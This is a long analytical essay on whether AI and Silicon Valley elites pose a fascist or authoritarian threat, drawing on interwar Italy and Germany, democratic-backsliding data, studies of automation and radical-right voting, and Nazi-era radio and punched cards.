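The historian Jill Lepore worries about many of the same people but explains the danger differently. In a 2024 essay for *The New Yorker*, she defined the "artificial state" as a digital communications infrastructure that political strategists and companies use to organise and automate political discussion. She developed the idea further in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). Such a state can develop without anyone overthrowing a government, as campaigns treat citizens as targets for tested messages and public business gradually comes to depend on systems that private companies own.

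An early case of automated politics is the Simulmatics Corporation, the subject of Lepore's 2020 book *If Then*. It sorted American voters into 480 types and used a computer to estimate how each type would react to the issues of the 1960 presidential election. Its client was John F. Kennedy's campaign, so automated politics didn't begin with fascist beliefs.

Lepore connects the wish to replace politicians with the technocracy movement of the 1930s. Its leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers to run North America and certificates for units of energy to replace money. The movement wanted to merge the United States, Canada, Mexico and Greenland, and Musk's grandfather supported it, according to *How Tech Authoritarianism Becomes Reality*, a post on Durán's website, The Nerd Reich. The movement is poor evidence about Musk's own politics, but better evidence that rule by engineers has a history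 of its own. Its members wore matching grey suits and despised elections, but they had no militia and never came near power.

Lepore's account is much better than the fascism thesis at describing a country where free elections continue while a few companies control most of what voters see. It also leads to different remedies, such as rules on campaigning and on who may own public infrastructure. It is less useful when the threat is police violence or mass deportation, which is often what people mean by fascism.

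### From the builders to the regime

Even if some of the industry's leaders do hold fascist beliefs, it doesn't follow that their technology produces fascist regimes. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley, pointed out to KQED that the United States admitted the scientists behind Nazi Germany's V-2 rocket and put them to work on its space programme. Kishi became prime minister of a democratic Japan in 1957. According to *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought technological rationality had become a form of domination, but that the techniques themselves could serve repression or liberation. The examples of Kishi and the rocket scientists are less reassuring about technologists, because these men worked for very different governments.

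The industry's leaders also disagree. Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor, argues in Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026) that a small class of billionaires has become radical but the technology world in general has not. O'Mara's history suggests that commercial interest explains many of the industry's political shifts. Chipmakers found allies among Republicans in the 1980s, when they wanted help against Japanese competitors, and internet companies got on well with Bill Clinton's Democrats. Some executives turned back to the Republicans after Joe Biden's administration brought antitrust cases and supported unions.

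Ideology is part of the explanation too. TNI's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* describes a reactionary strand in Silicon Valley that was visible by the 1990s and promoted by the investment guru George Gilder, and O'Mara herself thinks business and ideology are "all bound up together". The profit motive is little protection against fascism in any case, because a company that will work for any government will work for a fascist one. Such a company would be a collaborator, though, and somebody else would have to bring the regime to power.

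A harder objection is that corporate rule has neither the mass movement nor the strong state of historical fascism. Durand Folco answers the first point by looking at a coalition instead of an industry. He concedes that the billionaires do not dream of a glorious past, but argues that they share power with Trump's movement, which has the voters and the nostalgia. On the second point, Quinn Slobodian, co-author of a book on Musk, argues in Truthout's *Musk and Silicon Valley Aren’t Libertarian* that the big technology companies want a closer relationship with the state than they had before.

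Both replies are reasonable, but they change the claim. In Paxton's terms, technology companies would be the established elites who cooperate with a fascist party, as conservative politicians did in Italy and Germany. Whether the coalition is fascist would then depend mostly on the party.

Democratic governments buy the same tools. McQuillan sees a sign of spreading technofascism in Britain, where the Labour government is pooling public data and contracting out important parts of the health service to the software company Palantir. It could equally be a sign that we can't infer much about a regime from the tools it buys, since British voters can still remove the government. Democracies can also restrain the companies. Cabello Fernández-Delgado criticises McQuillan for dismissing European data-protection law, citing Meta, which held back its Threads platform from the European Union largely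 for fear of litigation.

### Which word fits

In 2025, KQED asked O'Mara about several possible terms. She rejected "technocracy" because technocrats are non-partisan experts who work patiently inside institutions, like Franklin Roosevelt's advisers in the 1930s, whereas DOGE was cutting agencies that such experts had built. She also rejected "techno-libertarian", because a government that bans certain words from its own documents is trying to steer society. She was wary of "techno-fascism" because she found the movement too hostile to bureaucracy. She saw one consistent theme, "techno-optimism", a belief that more technology is better, combined with suspicion of government officials.

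Her term is accurate, but it describes an attitude rather than a way of governing, and an optimist about technology could support almost any party. In *The Technofascist Mind*, Stephen Diehl considers the stronger word, "fascist", apt in many ways, but thinks it misses what is distinctive about a patchwork of ideas for radically reshaping society.

Using one label for Yarvin's blog, a welfare algorithm and Nazi Germany also makes the label less informative, because someone who hears it can't tell whether to expect a war, a purge or poorly run welfare services. Defenders of the word can reply, as Eco might have, that waiting for every feature of fascism to appear would mean waiting too long. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff uses the word in the title of his 2026 book, *AI and the New Fascism*, and re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff* quotes his description of DOGE's methods as "a combination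 of surprise, intimidation and hacker tactics".

O'Mara's reason for avoiding the word can also be challenged. DOGE dismissed officials, but as McQuillan emphasises, it also brought together data that agencies had kept apart to prevent abuse. A state can therefore lose staff and gain power at the same time. That would suit any authoritarian government, including a fascist one.

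## How democracies have ended, and what the 1930s can and cannot show

Most warnings about fascism draw on the failure of democracy in Italy and Germany. In both countries, a crisis weakened the government, parliament could no longer produce a majority, and conservative leaders offered the fascists a share of power. The fascists then used emergency powers to destroy their rivals. At several points, people who were not fascists could have stopped them.

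### Italy, 1919 to 1925

Italy was on the winning side in the First World War, but many Italians thought the peace settlement had cheated them of territory. In the election of November 1919, the Socialists won 156 of the 508 seats and a new Catholic party won 100, so the liberals who had governed for decades lost their majority. Mussolini's movement won no seats. The Socialists refused to join any cabinet, and the Catholics and liberals distrusted each other, which led to a series of weak governments.

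Giovanni Giolitti, a liberal prime minister, brought the Fascists into parliament. For the election of May 1921 he put them on a joint list with his own supporters, hoping to use them against the Socialists and make them more moderate. The Fascists won 35 seats, and their squads went on attacking Socialist offices and town councils, often while the police looked on or helped.

In October 1922 Mussolini threatened to march on Rome. The government drafted a decree of martial law, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign it. The marchers were poorly armed, and most historians think the army could have dispersed them. The king then made Mussolini prime minister of a coalition in which Fascists held a minority of the ministries.

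*The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (Cornell, Møller and Skaaning, 2017) dates the end of Italian democracy to 1922. But Mussolini took more than two years to become a dictator, and parliament helped him. It gave him emergency powers over taxation and administration for a year. In 1923 it passed the Acerbo Law, which awarded two-thirds of the seats to whichever list came first with at least a quarter of the vote. Many liberals voted for the law. The Fascist-led list won about 65% of the vote in April 1924, after a violent campaign.

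That June, Fascists murdered Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy who had denounced the election. Most of the opposition walked out of parliament and waited for the king to dismiss Mussolini, but the king did nothing. In January 1925 Mussolini accepted responsibility for the violence and dared his opponents to act. Over the next two years he silenced the opposition press, freed himself from parliamentary control and banned the other parties.

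### Germany, 1930 to 1933

Germany's first democracy, the Weimar Republic, worked fairly well in the later 1920s. In March 1930 its last majority coalition broke up in a dispute over how to pay for unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg, a conservative former field marshal, then appointed Heinrich Brüning as chancellor, although Brüning had no majority in the Reichstag, the lower house of parliament. Brüning relied on Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president issue emergency decrees that stood unless the Reichstag revoked them. When the Reichstag revoked one, Brüning called an early election, and the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

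Rule by decree became normal. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and five in 1932, while emergency decrees rose from five to 66. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held 319 of the 608 seats. They would never have governed together, but no one could form a majority without one of them. The choice of chancellor therefore rested with Hindenburg and the small circle around him. Also in July, the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, used Article 48 to depose the Social Democrat-led government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. The republic's defenders thus lost control of the Prussian police six months before Hitler took office.

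Hitler's appointment was still avoidable. The Nazis lost 34 seats in another election in November 1932, and the party was short of money. But Papen, who had lost the chancellorship to a rival, wanted to return to power and persuaded Hindenburg that a mostly conservative cabinet could control Hitler. On 30 January 1933 Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, with only two other Nazis in the cabinet.

The Nazis destroyed their rivals in less than six months. After a fire at the Reichstag on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending freedom of speech and assembly, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. Even then, the Nazis won only 43.9% of the vote in March. They needed a two-thirds majority for the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag. When the deputies voted, the Communists were in custody or in hiding, and storm troopers were in the building.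 The Catholic Centre Party voted in favour, and only the Social Democrats voted against. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party.

### Politicians, voters and conservative parties

Juan Linz built a theory of democratic breakdown around politicians like Giolitti and Papen. In *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978), he called a party disloyal if it rejects the democratic system and is willing to overthrow it. A semi-loyal party follows the rules itself but excuses, shields or bargains with people who break them. Disloyal parties are common and often small, but Linz thought that democracies were in much greater danger when semi-loyal politicians treated a disloyal party as a possible partner. A practical test of a party's loyalty is how it responds to violence by people it finds useful.

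Nancy Bermeo reached a similar conclusion by studying voters. *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times* (2003) examines failed democracies in interwar Europe and later in South America, and finds that most citizens had not abandoned democracy for extremist parties. Polarisation was worst in the streets, among small groups of vocal militants. Political elites mistook the militants' views for public opinion, and it was mainly the elites who ended democracy. Germany fits this account least well, since more than a third of voters chose the Nazis in July 1932 and that support was why Papen needed Hitler.

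Daniel Ziblatt's *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017) compares Britain with Germany to explain why some conservatives made such bargains and others did not. British Conservatives built a large, professional party organisation in the nineteenth century and learned that they could win elections with a wide electorate. German conservatives relied on unequal voting rules and on outside pressure groups to campaign for them. When the main conservative party's vote fell to 14% in 1928, its organisation was too weak to resist its own radicals. They made the press owner Alfred Hugenberg its leader, and he allied it with Hitler. On this theory, a strong centre-right party protects democracy, which benefits even people who would never vote for it.

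### Why older democracies survived

The shocks of the interwar years hit many countries that remained democratic. Cornell and colleagues compared all periods of democracy between 1918 and 1939, counting 44 under a minimal definition that requires only genuinely competitive elections. Twenty-seven broke down, and 17 lasted until 1939 or close to it.

Within Europe and the former British settler colonies, a democracy's age best predicted whether it broke down between the wars. Democracy broke down in none of the 12 countries that had at least ten years of electoral democracy before the First World War, but in 12 of the 15 that did not. With other factors held equal, economic crisis was not an important cause. Several of the new democracies, including Italy's and Poland's, failed years before the Great Depression.

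Established parties in the older democracies kept their voters and worked together against extremists. In Denmark, three of the four main parties agreed on a large economic settlement on the day Hitler became chancellor. The Danish Conservative leader condemned his party's youth wing for wearing fascist-style uniforms and had its leaders replaced. When the Belgian fascist Léon Degrelle stood in a Brussels by-election in 1937, all the other parties, including the Communists, backed a single opponent, who beat him badly.

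This evidence raises a problem for Linz and Bermeo, because if a country's history predicted so well whether its democracy would survive, politicians' choices may have mattered less than close accounts of 1922 or 1933 suggest. Germany, Austria and Italy were all new democracies with a strong class of aristocratic landowners, and Cornell and colleagues find their failure hardly surprising. But Finland and Czechoslovakia were also new democracies, and they survived the Depression with hostile dictatorships next door. Finland had also fought a civil war in 1918. Its government banned communist activity in 1930 and then put down the radical right by force. An unfavourable history seems to have made a democracy fragile without making its failure inevitable.

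The 12 survivors are also a small and similar group, mostly rich and concentrated in north-western Europe and the English-speaking world, so something other than age may have protected them. The study ends in 1939. France was one of these old democracies, and in July 1940, after Germany had defeated it, its parliament voted to give Marshal Pétain full powers.

Even in the 1920s and 1930s, most democracies that failed did not become fascist states. In Poland, the war hero Józef Piłsudski seized power and kept a parliament, which he controlled by manipulating elections. In Romania, the king dismissed elected governments and appointed prime ministers who then arranged landslide election victories for themselves. Estonia's right-wing government carried out a coup in 1934 to stop a movement further to the right. Of the 12 European countries in the study where democracy broke down, only Italy and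 Germany clearly became fascist, though some scholars would add Austria.

### The newer pattern

Coups became the usual way for democracies to end during the Cold War, then became rarer. Bermeo found in 2016 that the chance of a coup attempt against a democracy had reached a 30-year low after 1995, and that successful coups had fallen almost to zero by the early 2000s. Coups by elected leaders against their own constitutions also declined, from five in the 1990s to one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. The share of successful coups whose leaders promised to restore democracy rose from 35% before 1990 to 85% afterwards. The promise usually meant little. Of the 12 such coups against democracies between 1990 and 2012, only one, in Lesotho, led to a substantial improvement in rights.

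Instead, it became more common for elected leaders to remove the checks on their power one at a time by legal means, a process Bermeo calls executive aggrandisement. In Türkiye, a referendum in 2010 gave the president the right to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A law in 2014 gave the justice minister more power over judicial appointments and discipline, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months. No single step looks like the end of democracy, so opponents have trouble finding a moment to rally people. The leader can also point to a vote in favour of each change.

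Levitsky and Ziblatt brought this pattern to a wide readership in *How Democracies Die* (2018). They argued that constitutions depend on two unwritten norms. Parties must accept their rivals as legitimate and must not use their legal powers to the full. A president who packs a court may break no law but still violates the second norm. Like Linz, they put much of the responsibility on established parties, which can refuse to nominate or ally with a would-be autocrat.

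Mussolini and Hitler also used votes and decrees, so the contrast with the 1930s can be exaggerated. The Acerbo Law would be a clear case of executive aggrandisement today. The main differences are that both men had private armies and that Hitler did in months what has typically taken recent leaders years.

### How bad the present wave is

Staffan Lindberg, the founder of V-Dem, identifies three periods in which democracy retreated: the mid-1920s to the early 1940s, the early 1960s to the late 1970s, and the late 1990s to the present, according to Re: Russia. In 2005, V-Dem's data showed 12 countries becoming more autocratic and 27 becoming more democratic. By 2025, 44 were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Those 44 countries contain 41% of the world's people, a record.

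Nord and colleagues cite Lindberg's conclusion that the present wave of autocratisation is worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. V-Dem counts a country as autocratising once small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on its 0-to-1 scale of electoral democracy. Both a dictatorship that becomes harsher and a democracy that weakens but survives can qualify, so a worse wave doesn't necessarily mean that more democracies have ended. About 70% of the declines in the present wave have at some point been reversed.

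The United States' score for liberal democracy fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, a loss of 24%, and its world rank fell from 20th to 51st. Even Hungary under Orbán took more than four years to fall that far. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger fall in a single year, all because of military coups or, in Tunisia, a self-coup.

V-Dem still rates the country as an electoral democracy, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because V-Dem reassesses most of its election indicators only in election years. Their steady scores for 2025 therefore reflect the vote of November 2024. The 2026 midterm elections will be the first test of these indicators under the present administration.

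Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators think Nord and colleagues overstate some of their conclusions. They point out that the world average for liberal democracy barely moved between 2024 and 2025, from 0.374 to 0.372, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. But they accept the American figures. They also stress that coups, which Bermeo described as declining in 2016, have returned in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Myanmar and elsewhere. Attention to Washington tends to obscure this trend.

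The American case also complicates the lesson that old democracies are safe. In the 1930s they survived, and most became slightly more democratic by V-Dem's measure. American democracy has now declined sharply without a depression or a world war. It has not broken down, so the pattern of old democracies surviving still holds, but long experience has protected American institutions less well than the interwar record would suggest.

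### Looking for the wrong danger

In *How Democracy Ends*, the political theorist Runciman (2018) argues that fear of repeating the 1930s may be a danger, because democracy may fail in a way that people watching for tanks and shouting dictators do not recognise. He thinks Western societies are now too rich, old and networked to repeat that decade, and that people know too well what went wrong.

Runciman discusses three kinds of failure. The first is a coup, including quieter versions that need no force. The second is a catastrophe, such as nuclear war or severe climate change, which could destroy democracy along with much else, or leave voters and politicians too frightened to decide anything. The third is technological takeover, by which he meant fairly simple machines that mine data and make decisions people are too busy to make, under the control of companies that answer to almost nobody.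 Elections, courts and newspapers could all continue but have less and less influence over decisions.

These dangers call for different defences. A loyal army, for example, offers some protection against a coup but none against a takeover that no one resists. The dangers can also combine. The Reichstag fire, a small catastrophe by Runciman's standards, gave Hitler his excuse for emergency rule.

Runciman wrote that political violence stayed at the fringes of Western democracies, and that the losers of American presidential elections had always accepted the result. Less than three years later, Trump's refusal to accept defeat and the attack on the Capitol contradicted both claims. The book's argument about technology has held up better, since far more capable software can now take over such decisions.

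Defenders of the interwar comparison reply that it is useful mainly for describing how people who were not fascists behaved. In an article published on the eve of the 2016 American election and quoted by Cornell and colleagues, Levitsky and Ziblatt compared mainstream Republicans' tolerance of Trump with the political dynamics of Italy in the 1920s and Germany in the 1930s. Andrews (2021), reviewing four books on the period, similarly writes that fascists did not start the decline that brought them to power. Economic troubles and muddled leadership had already weakened governments across Europe. On this view, the conduct of conservatives such as Papen is worth studying even where there are no men in uniform.

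The comparison with the 1930s is much weaker as a forecast. The political scientist Kurt Weyland said on the podcast Democracy Paradox that it is hard even to imagine the coincidence of crises that did so much damage in the interwar years. *Democratic Decline in the United States*, by Kaufman and Haggard, instead compares the country with Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary, where elected leaders dismantled democracy from within. Those cases are closer in time and method, but the interwar cases are still the best evidence on what happens when a mainstream party believes it can control an extremist ally.

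A false forecast may also do some good. Cornell and colleagues note that historical analogies often fail because people know the history and try to keep it from repeating. If fear of another 1933 makes a conservative leader refuse a bargain, the forecast will be wrong partly because people took it seriously.

### What depended on technology

Information technology had little to do with the decisions that brought Mussolini and Hitler into office. Italy had no regular radio service until 1924, and Hitler first spoke on the radio after he became chancellor. Giolitti shared his electoral list with the Fascists, the king refused to sign the martial law decree, Hindenburg governed without a majority, and Papen bargained with Hitler. Each could have acted differently without any new technology, as could the liberals who voted for the Acerbo Law and the Centre deputies who voted for the Enabling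 Act.

Communications mattered more in building the movements. Fascist squads seized telephone and telegraph offices during the March on Rome. Hugenberg owned newspapers, a news agency and a film company, and his joint campaign with Hitler against war reparations in 1929 brought the Nazis national publicity, though historians dispute how much it helped them. Even so, that publicity depended on an alliance Hugenberg could have refused.

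The fascists relied on information technology most directly when destroying their rivals. The decree that followed the Reichstag fire allowed the police to open letters and listen to telephone calls, and both regimes shut down opposition newspapers. The fascists already controlled the government by then, so these tools helped them keep power rather than win it.

AI could matter earlier by giving politicians a false picture of what the public wants. The elites Bermeo describes acted on such a picture, which they got from the crowds in the streets. Software that can imitate thousands of angry citizens could mislead a party leader in the same way, and make a bargain with extremists look like his only means of keeping his voters.

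## Whether job losses from AI would feed a fascist movement

AI could help a fascist movement even if nobody used it for politics. Stürmer and Carrigan preferred to read McQuillan as saying that AI worsens social conflicts that fascists then promise to solve. People usually have conflict over jobs in mind. In this argument, AI destroys jobs, the people who lose them turn to the radical right, and a radical-right movement takes power. Researchers have studied the first two steps closely, though most of the research on voting concerns older technology.

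### Jobs so far

The most detailed figures come from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks, then tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026. They found no sign of mass job losses. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

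Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations employ about 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in data through July 2025. Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by laying them off. There is no similar gap among older workers.

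Economists dispute whether AI is the cause. Some economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But they concede that exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. They present their results as a description and don't claim to prove that AI caused the gap.

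Other researchers have found even smaller effects on employment. The business blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described the difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and those insulated from it as small and insignificant. The blog adds that an IMF analysis of Denmark reached the same conclusion. However, SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, cites studies that found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in both the United States and Britain.

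Losses of this kind seem unlikely to start a mass movement. A factory closure gives a whole town the same grievance at once, but a graduate who sends out 200 applications and gets no offer may not know whether to blame AI, interest rates or bad luck. Still, blocked careers can make educated people receptive to extremists. Job prospects for German graduates were dismal in the early 1930s, and Nazi students took over the national student union in July 1931, 18 months before Hitler became chancellor. The American figures also end in June 2026, when they were still getting worse, so they are little guide to how large the losses might become.

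### Robots and the radical right

The best evidence on the second step concerns industrial robots. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A welder who had lost his job to a robot might now be driving a van, so instead of using people's current jobs, the paper estimated which occupations people with their education and background would probably have had in the same region before the robots came. It then combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those occupations and how fast the country was installing robots.

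National politics might also affect how many robots a country's firms buy. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier version of the study, addresses this problem by predicting each country's robot adoption from the pace in other countries. A change of government in Italy, for example, should have little effect on how many robots German carmakers install.

The researchers found a large effect. Bocconi, their university in Milan, reports that a person three-quarters of the way up the ranking of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than a person a quarter of the way up, when average support for such parties was only about 5%. In northern France in 2002, the gap reached 6.5 points. The result held when the researchers allowed for hostility to immigration, traditional values and other known reasons for voting this way. More exposed people were also less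 satisfied with democracy.

Losing out to a machine doesn't obviously make people right-wing. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspected the decline of trade unions was part of the reason the reaction took that form, and that the team was collecting data to test this. If he is right, the same job losses could have quite different political effects in a country with strong unions.

These votes are also weak evidence about fascism, because Paxton's definition would exclude most of the parties, which had no militias and did not propose to abolish elections. The study shows that automation can enlarge the pool of voters a fascist party might draw on.

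The American evidence is more dramatic but less certain. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared the Republican vote share in 2012 and 2016 and found that it rose more where exposure to robots had grown more. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure had stopped growing in the years just before the election. They rightly advise caution about this estimate, because Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few voters could have decided the result.

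### From factories to offices

Robots mostly replaced manual workers without degrees, and in the United States men's jobs and wages suffered most. AI affects a different group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that women are more exposed to AI than men on average, and Digital Applied reports that the most exposed workers earn roughly 47% more than the unexposed. Well-paid graduates have generally been less likely than manual workers to vote for the radical right, so the European results may overstate AI's effect on voting.

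In an interview, Gultasli's *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, the political scientist Jason Anastasopoulos argues that AI is displacing intellectual and highly skilled work as well as manual labour. He thinks populists may start to recruit these skilled workers instead of concentrating on the working class. He offers no voting data for this prediction, but it is plausible because a lawyer or programmer who has to take a much worse job loses status as well as income. These recruits would also bring skills that a movement needs, such as writing, organising and raising money.

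Much would depend on what work the displaced workers could find. Frey and colleagues point out that telephone operators and dockworkers lost their jobs to automation in the twentieth century, but most American workers could move into better-paid ones, and automation met little resistance. In Britain between 1780 and 1840, by contrast, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 14%, the incomes of handloom weavers collapsed, and workers rioted against the machines. We can't infer from the studies of robots what would happen if AI could also do most of the new jobs, because industrial robots never came close to being able to do that.

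### Who voted for Hitler

Weimar Germany looks like the strongest case for the argument that job losses feed fascism. The Nazis won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932. Over the same period, unemployment rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million, according to *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà et al., 2021). These figures don't show whether the unemployed themselves voted for Hitler.

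*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) found that unemployed Germans mostly did not vote for the Nazis. The ballot was secret, so the records show how each district voted and who lived there, but not how any group voted. The district totals do limit the possibilities. If 300 of a district's 1,000 voters were shopkeepers and 900 of the 1,000 voted for the Nazis, then at least 200 shopkeepers must have done so, because only 100 people did not. The researchers calculated such limits across the country, then used a statistical model to estimate the true figures within them.

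King and colleagues estimate that the unemployed supported the Nazis less than the country as a whole did and leaned towards the Communists, or in Protestant areas partly towards the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among the group the researchers call the working poor, made up of self-employed shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers, domestic workers, and people who helped in a family business. In Catholic areas, the Church and its party kept many domestic workers from supporting the Nazis.

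An unemployed worker needed benefits and a job, and Communist policies catered to him directly. A shopkeeper who had lost much of his income but still had his shop got no help from unemployment insurance, and he had reason to fear a party that wanted to abolish private property. The Nazis promised to protect small owners and attacked both the government and big business.

These estimates are uncertain. In Protestant districts with high unemployment, the model puts the Nazi share among the self-employed at more than 90%, which is hard to take literally. King and colleagues say that their method cannot settle who voted for Hitler. *Climate of Hate*, a study of the modern German far right, cites earlier research in which unemployed voters tended towards extreme parties, both Nazi and Communist.

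Even if the estimates are right, unemployment could have helped the Nazis indirectly. Grocers earned less when their customers were out of work, and the growing Communist vote frightened property owners. An argument about AI should therefore consider more than the people who lose their jobs. A freelance translator whose fees have halved, or the owner of a café beside an office that has cut its staff, is in some ways closer to Hitler's typical voter than a dismissed clerk is.

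Office workers were not especially drawn to the Nazis. In Protestant areas, white-collar employees and manual workers both supported them at about the national rate. This is only mildly reassuring, because that rate was very high by 1932.

### What the government did about it

Other countries, such as the United States, had mass unemployment in the 1930s without electing fascists. The German government's response may explain part of the difference. Between 1930 and 1932, Chancellor Brüning used emergency decrees to raise taxes and cut spending on wages, benefits and services. Adjusted for inflation, central government spending fell by 14% and state spending by 8%.

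Galofré-Vilà and colleagues tested whether these cuts helped the Nazis. They followed about 100 cities and 1,000 districts through the four elections from 1930 to 1933, comparing each place with itself over time. They also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies but different taxes and spending. The Nazis gained more where austerity was harsher. When austerity was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical difference between one place and another, the Nazi vote tended to be a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher.

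Most of the effect in the cities came from cuts to health and welfare. Places where health spending fell more had larger rises in death rates and turned more strongly to the Nazis. Local unemployment had no statistically clear effect in most of the city comparisons. The link with tax rises was strongest in rural districts and in those with many self-employed people, which fits what King and colleagues found. In a pamphlet about Brüning's last decree, Hitler predicted that the decree would help his party to victory.

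Austerity was only one of several causes. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues also mention the banking collapse, radio propaganda and the long history of German antisemitism. But their findings suggest that governments have more influence over the outcome than they would if job losses led directly to fascism. Two countries could lose the same number of jobs to AI and get very different politics, depending on whether they protected people's incomes and public services.

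A government facing job losses from AI might also have more money than Brüning. Germany could not borrow abroad after 1930, and its tax revenue fell as the economy shrank. Automation usually raises output, and Colantone told Bocconi that firms adopting robots tend to be successful ones, whose profits could in principle pay for redistribution. The political difficulty is that many states rely heavily on taxing wages, so if income moved from workers to the owners of AI, governments would have to find a way to tax those owners.

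### From votes to power

Fascists needed more than a large vote to take power. Hitler became chancellor through a bargain with conservatives, and by then the share of eligible voters who voted Nazi had fallen from 31.1% to 26.5%, although unemployment was still very high. AI could put millions of people out of work and greatly increase the radical-right vote without producing a fascist government, if the other parties refused to cooperate with the radical right.

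How much job losses would help a fascist movement also depends on the voting system. In much of western Europe, a party that went from 5% to 8.5% of the vote would still need partners to govern. In the United States, a movement that has taken over one of the two main parties already has nearly half the vote, so a small shift can give it the presidency. Even a small effect of robots on American votes could therefore have mattered in 2016.

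### Who gets the blame

People who lose out to a machine may blame other people for it. Colantone says that those hurt by automation and those hurt by globalisation tend to vote in similar ways, and European radical-right parties campaigned far more against immigrants than against robots. A fascist party could likewise tell office workers who lost their jobs to AI that foreigners or a disloyal elite had ruined them.

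People could also direct their anger at the AI companies and the politicians close to them. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines between 1811 and 1813. In a 2017 Pew survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 85% of Americans favoured limiting machines to dangerous jobs, which must have included many supporters of both parties. If the coalition of technology billionaires and nationalists that Durand Folco describes were in office when the jobs disappeared, voters might well punish it. Job losses would then weaken the movement that critics call technofascist, and a left-wing party or a rival on the right could gain votes.

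Anastasopoulos expects populists to campaign against AI and promise to help the people it displaces. But he thinks that once in office, they often fail to keep those promises and may even cooperate with AI companies. He cites Trump as a populist who promotes AI.

The Nazis similarly went back on a promise to small shopkeepers to break up the big department stores. In 1933 Hitler reluctantly approved a rescue loan for Hermann Tietz, one of the largest chains, as its creditors forced out the Jewish family that owned it. The stores stayed open, and by then the shopkeepers could no longer object in a free election.

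## Information technology in the dictatorships of the twentieth century

Friedrich and Brzezinski thought that modern technology had made totalitarian rule possible, and Harari warned in 2018 that information technology would make dictatorships more efficient. German history offers two rough tests of whether better information tools produce tyranny, and both count against the idea. The parts of Germany with good radio reception did not turn to the Nazis sooner than the rest, and East Germany was not very hard to overthrow despite its enormous secret police. Once dictators had these tools, though, they used them to do a great deal of harm.

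### Radio before and after Hitler's appointment

German radio mostly avoided party politics in its early years, until the Weimar government introduced political news that favoured its own side. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) studied how access to radio affected support for the Nazis. It estimated how strong a signal each place should have received, based on the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. A hill could ruin a town's reception, but it was unlikely to affect the town's politics in any other way. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would have proved little, because households that bought a radio probably differed from their neighbours in income and politics.

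While the Weimar government controlled the news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. This effect reversed in the five weeks between Hitler's appointment and the last competitive election, in March 1933, when the stations broadcast pro-Nazi propaganda. Radio later helped the party enrol members and encouraged ordinary people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. The propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak.

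The same transmitters therefore hurt the Nazis and then helped them, depending on who ran the stations. But radio suited a new dictator better than newspapers did. Germany had several thousand newspapers with many owners, whereas Papen had already tightened the central government's control of broadcasting in 1932, so Hitler's ministers could use it at once.

Radio's small audience limited its influence both for and against the Nazis. Germany had about 4.3 million licensed sets at the start of 1933, or roughly one for every four households. News favorable to the republic also did not save it, since the Nazis made their major electoral gains while others controlled the stations.

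### Punched cards and the Holocaust

Writers on AI often cite the punched-card machines that IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, leased to the Nazis. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), for instance, describes them as a classic example of how anti-democratic regimes use technology to keep control.

The American inventor Herman Hollerith developed the punched-card system for the United States census of 1890. A clerk punched each person's answers into a card. Each column stood for a question, such as religion, and the position of the hole in the column stood for the answer. A sorting machine read one column at a time. A metal brush made contact through the hole and completed an electric circuit, which sent the card into the pocket for that answer. An operator could sort a city's cards by religion, then sort the cards from the Jewish pocket by occupation. This put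 the Jewish tailors in one pile and the Jewish bankers in another, and a second machine could count them.

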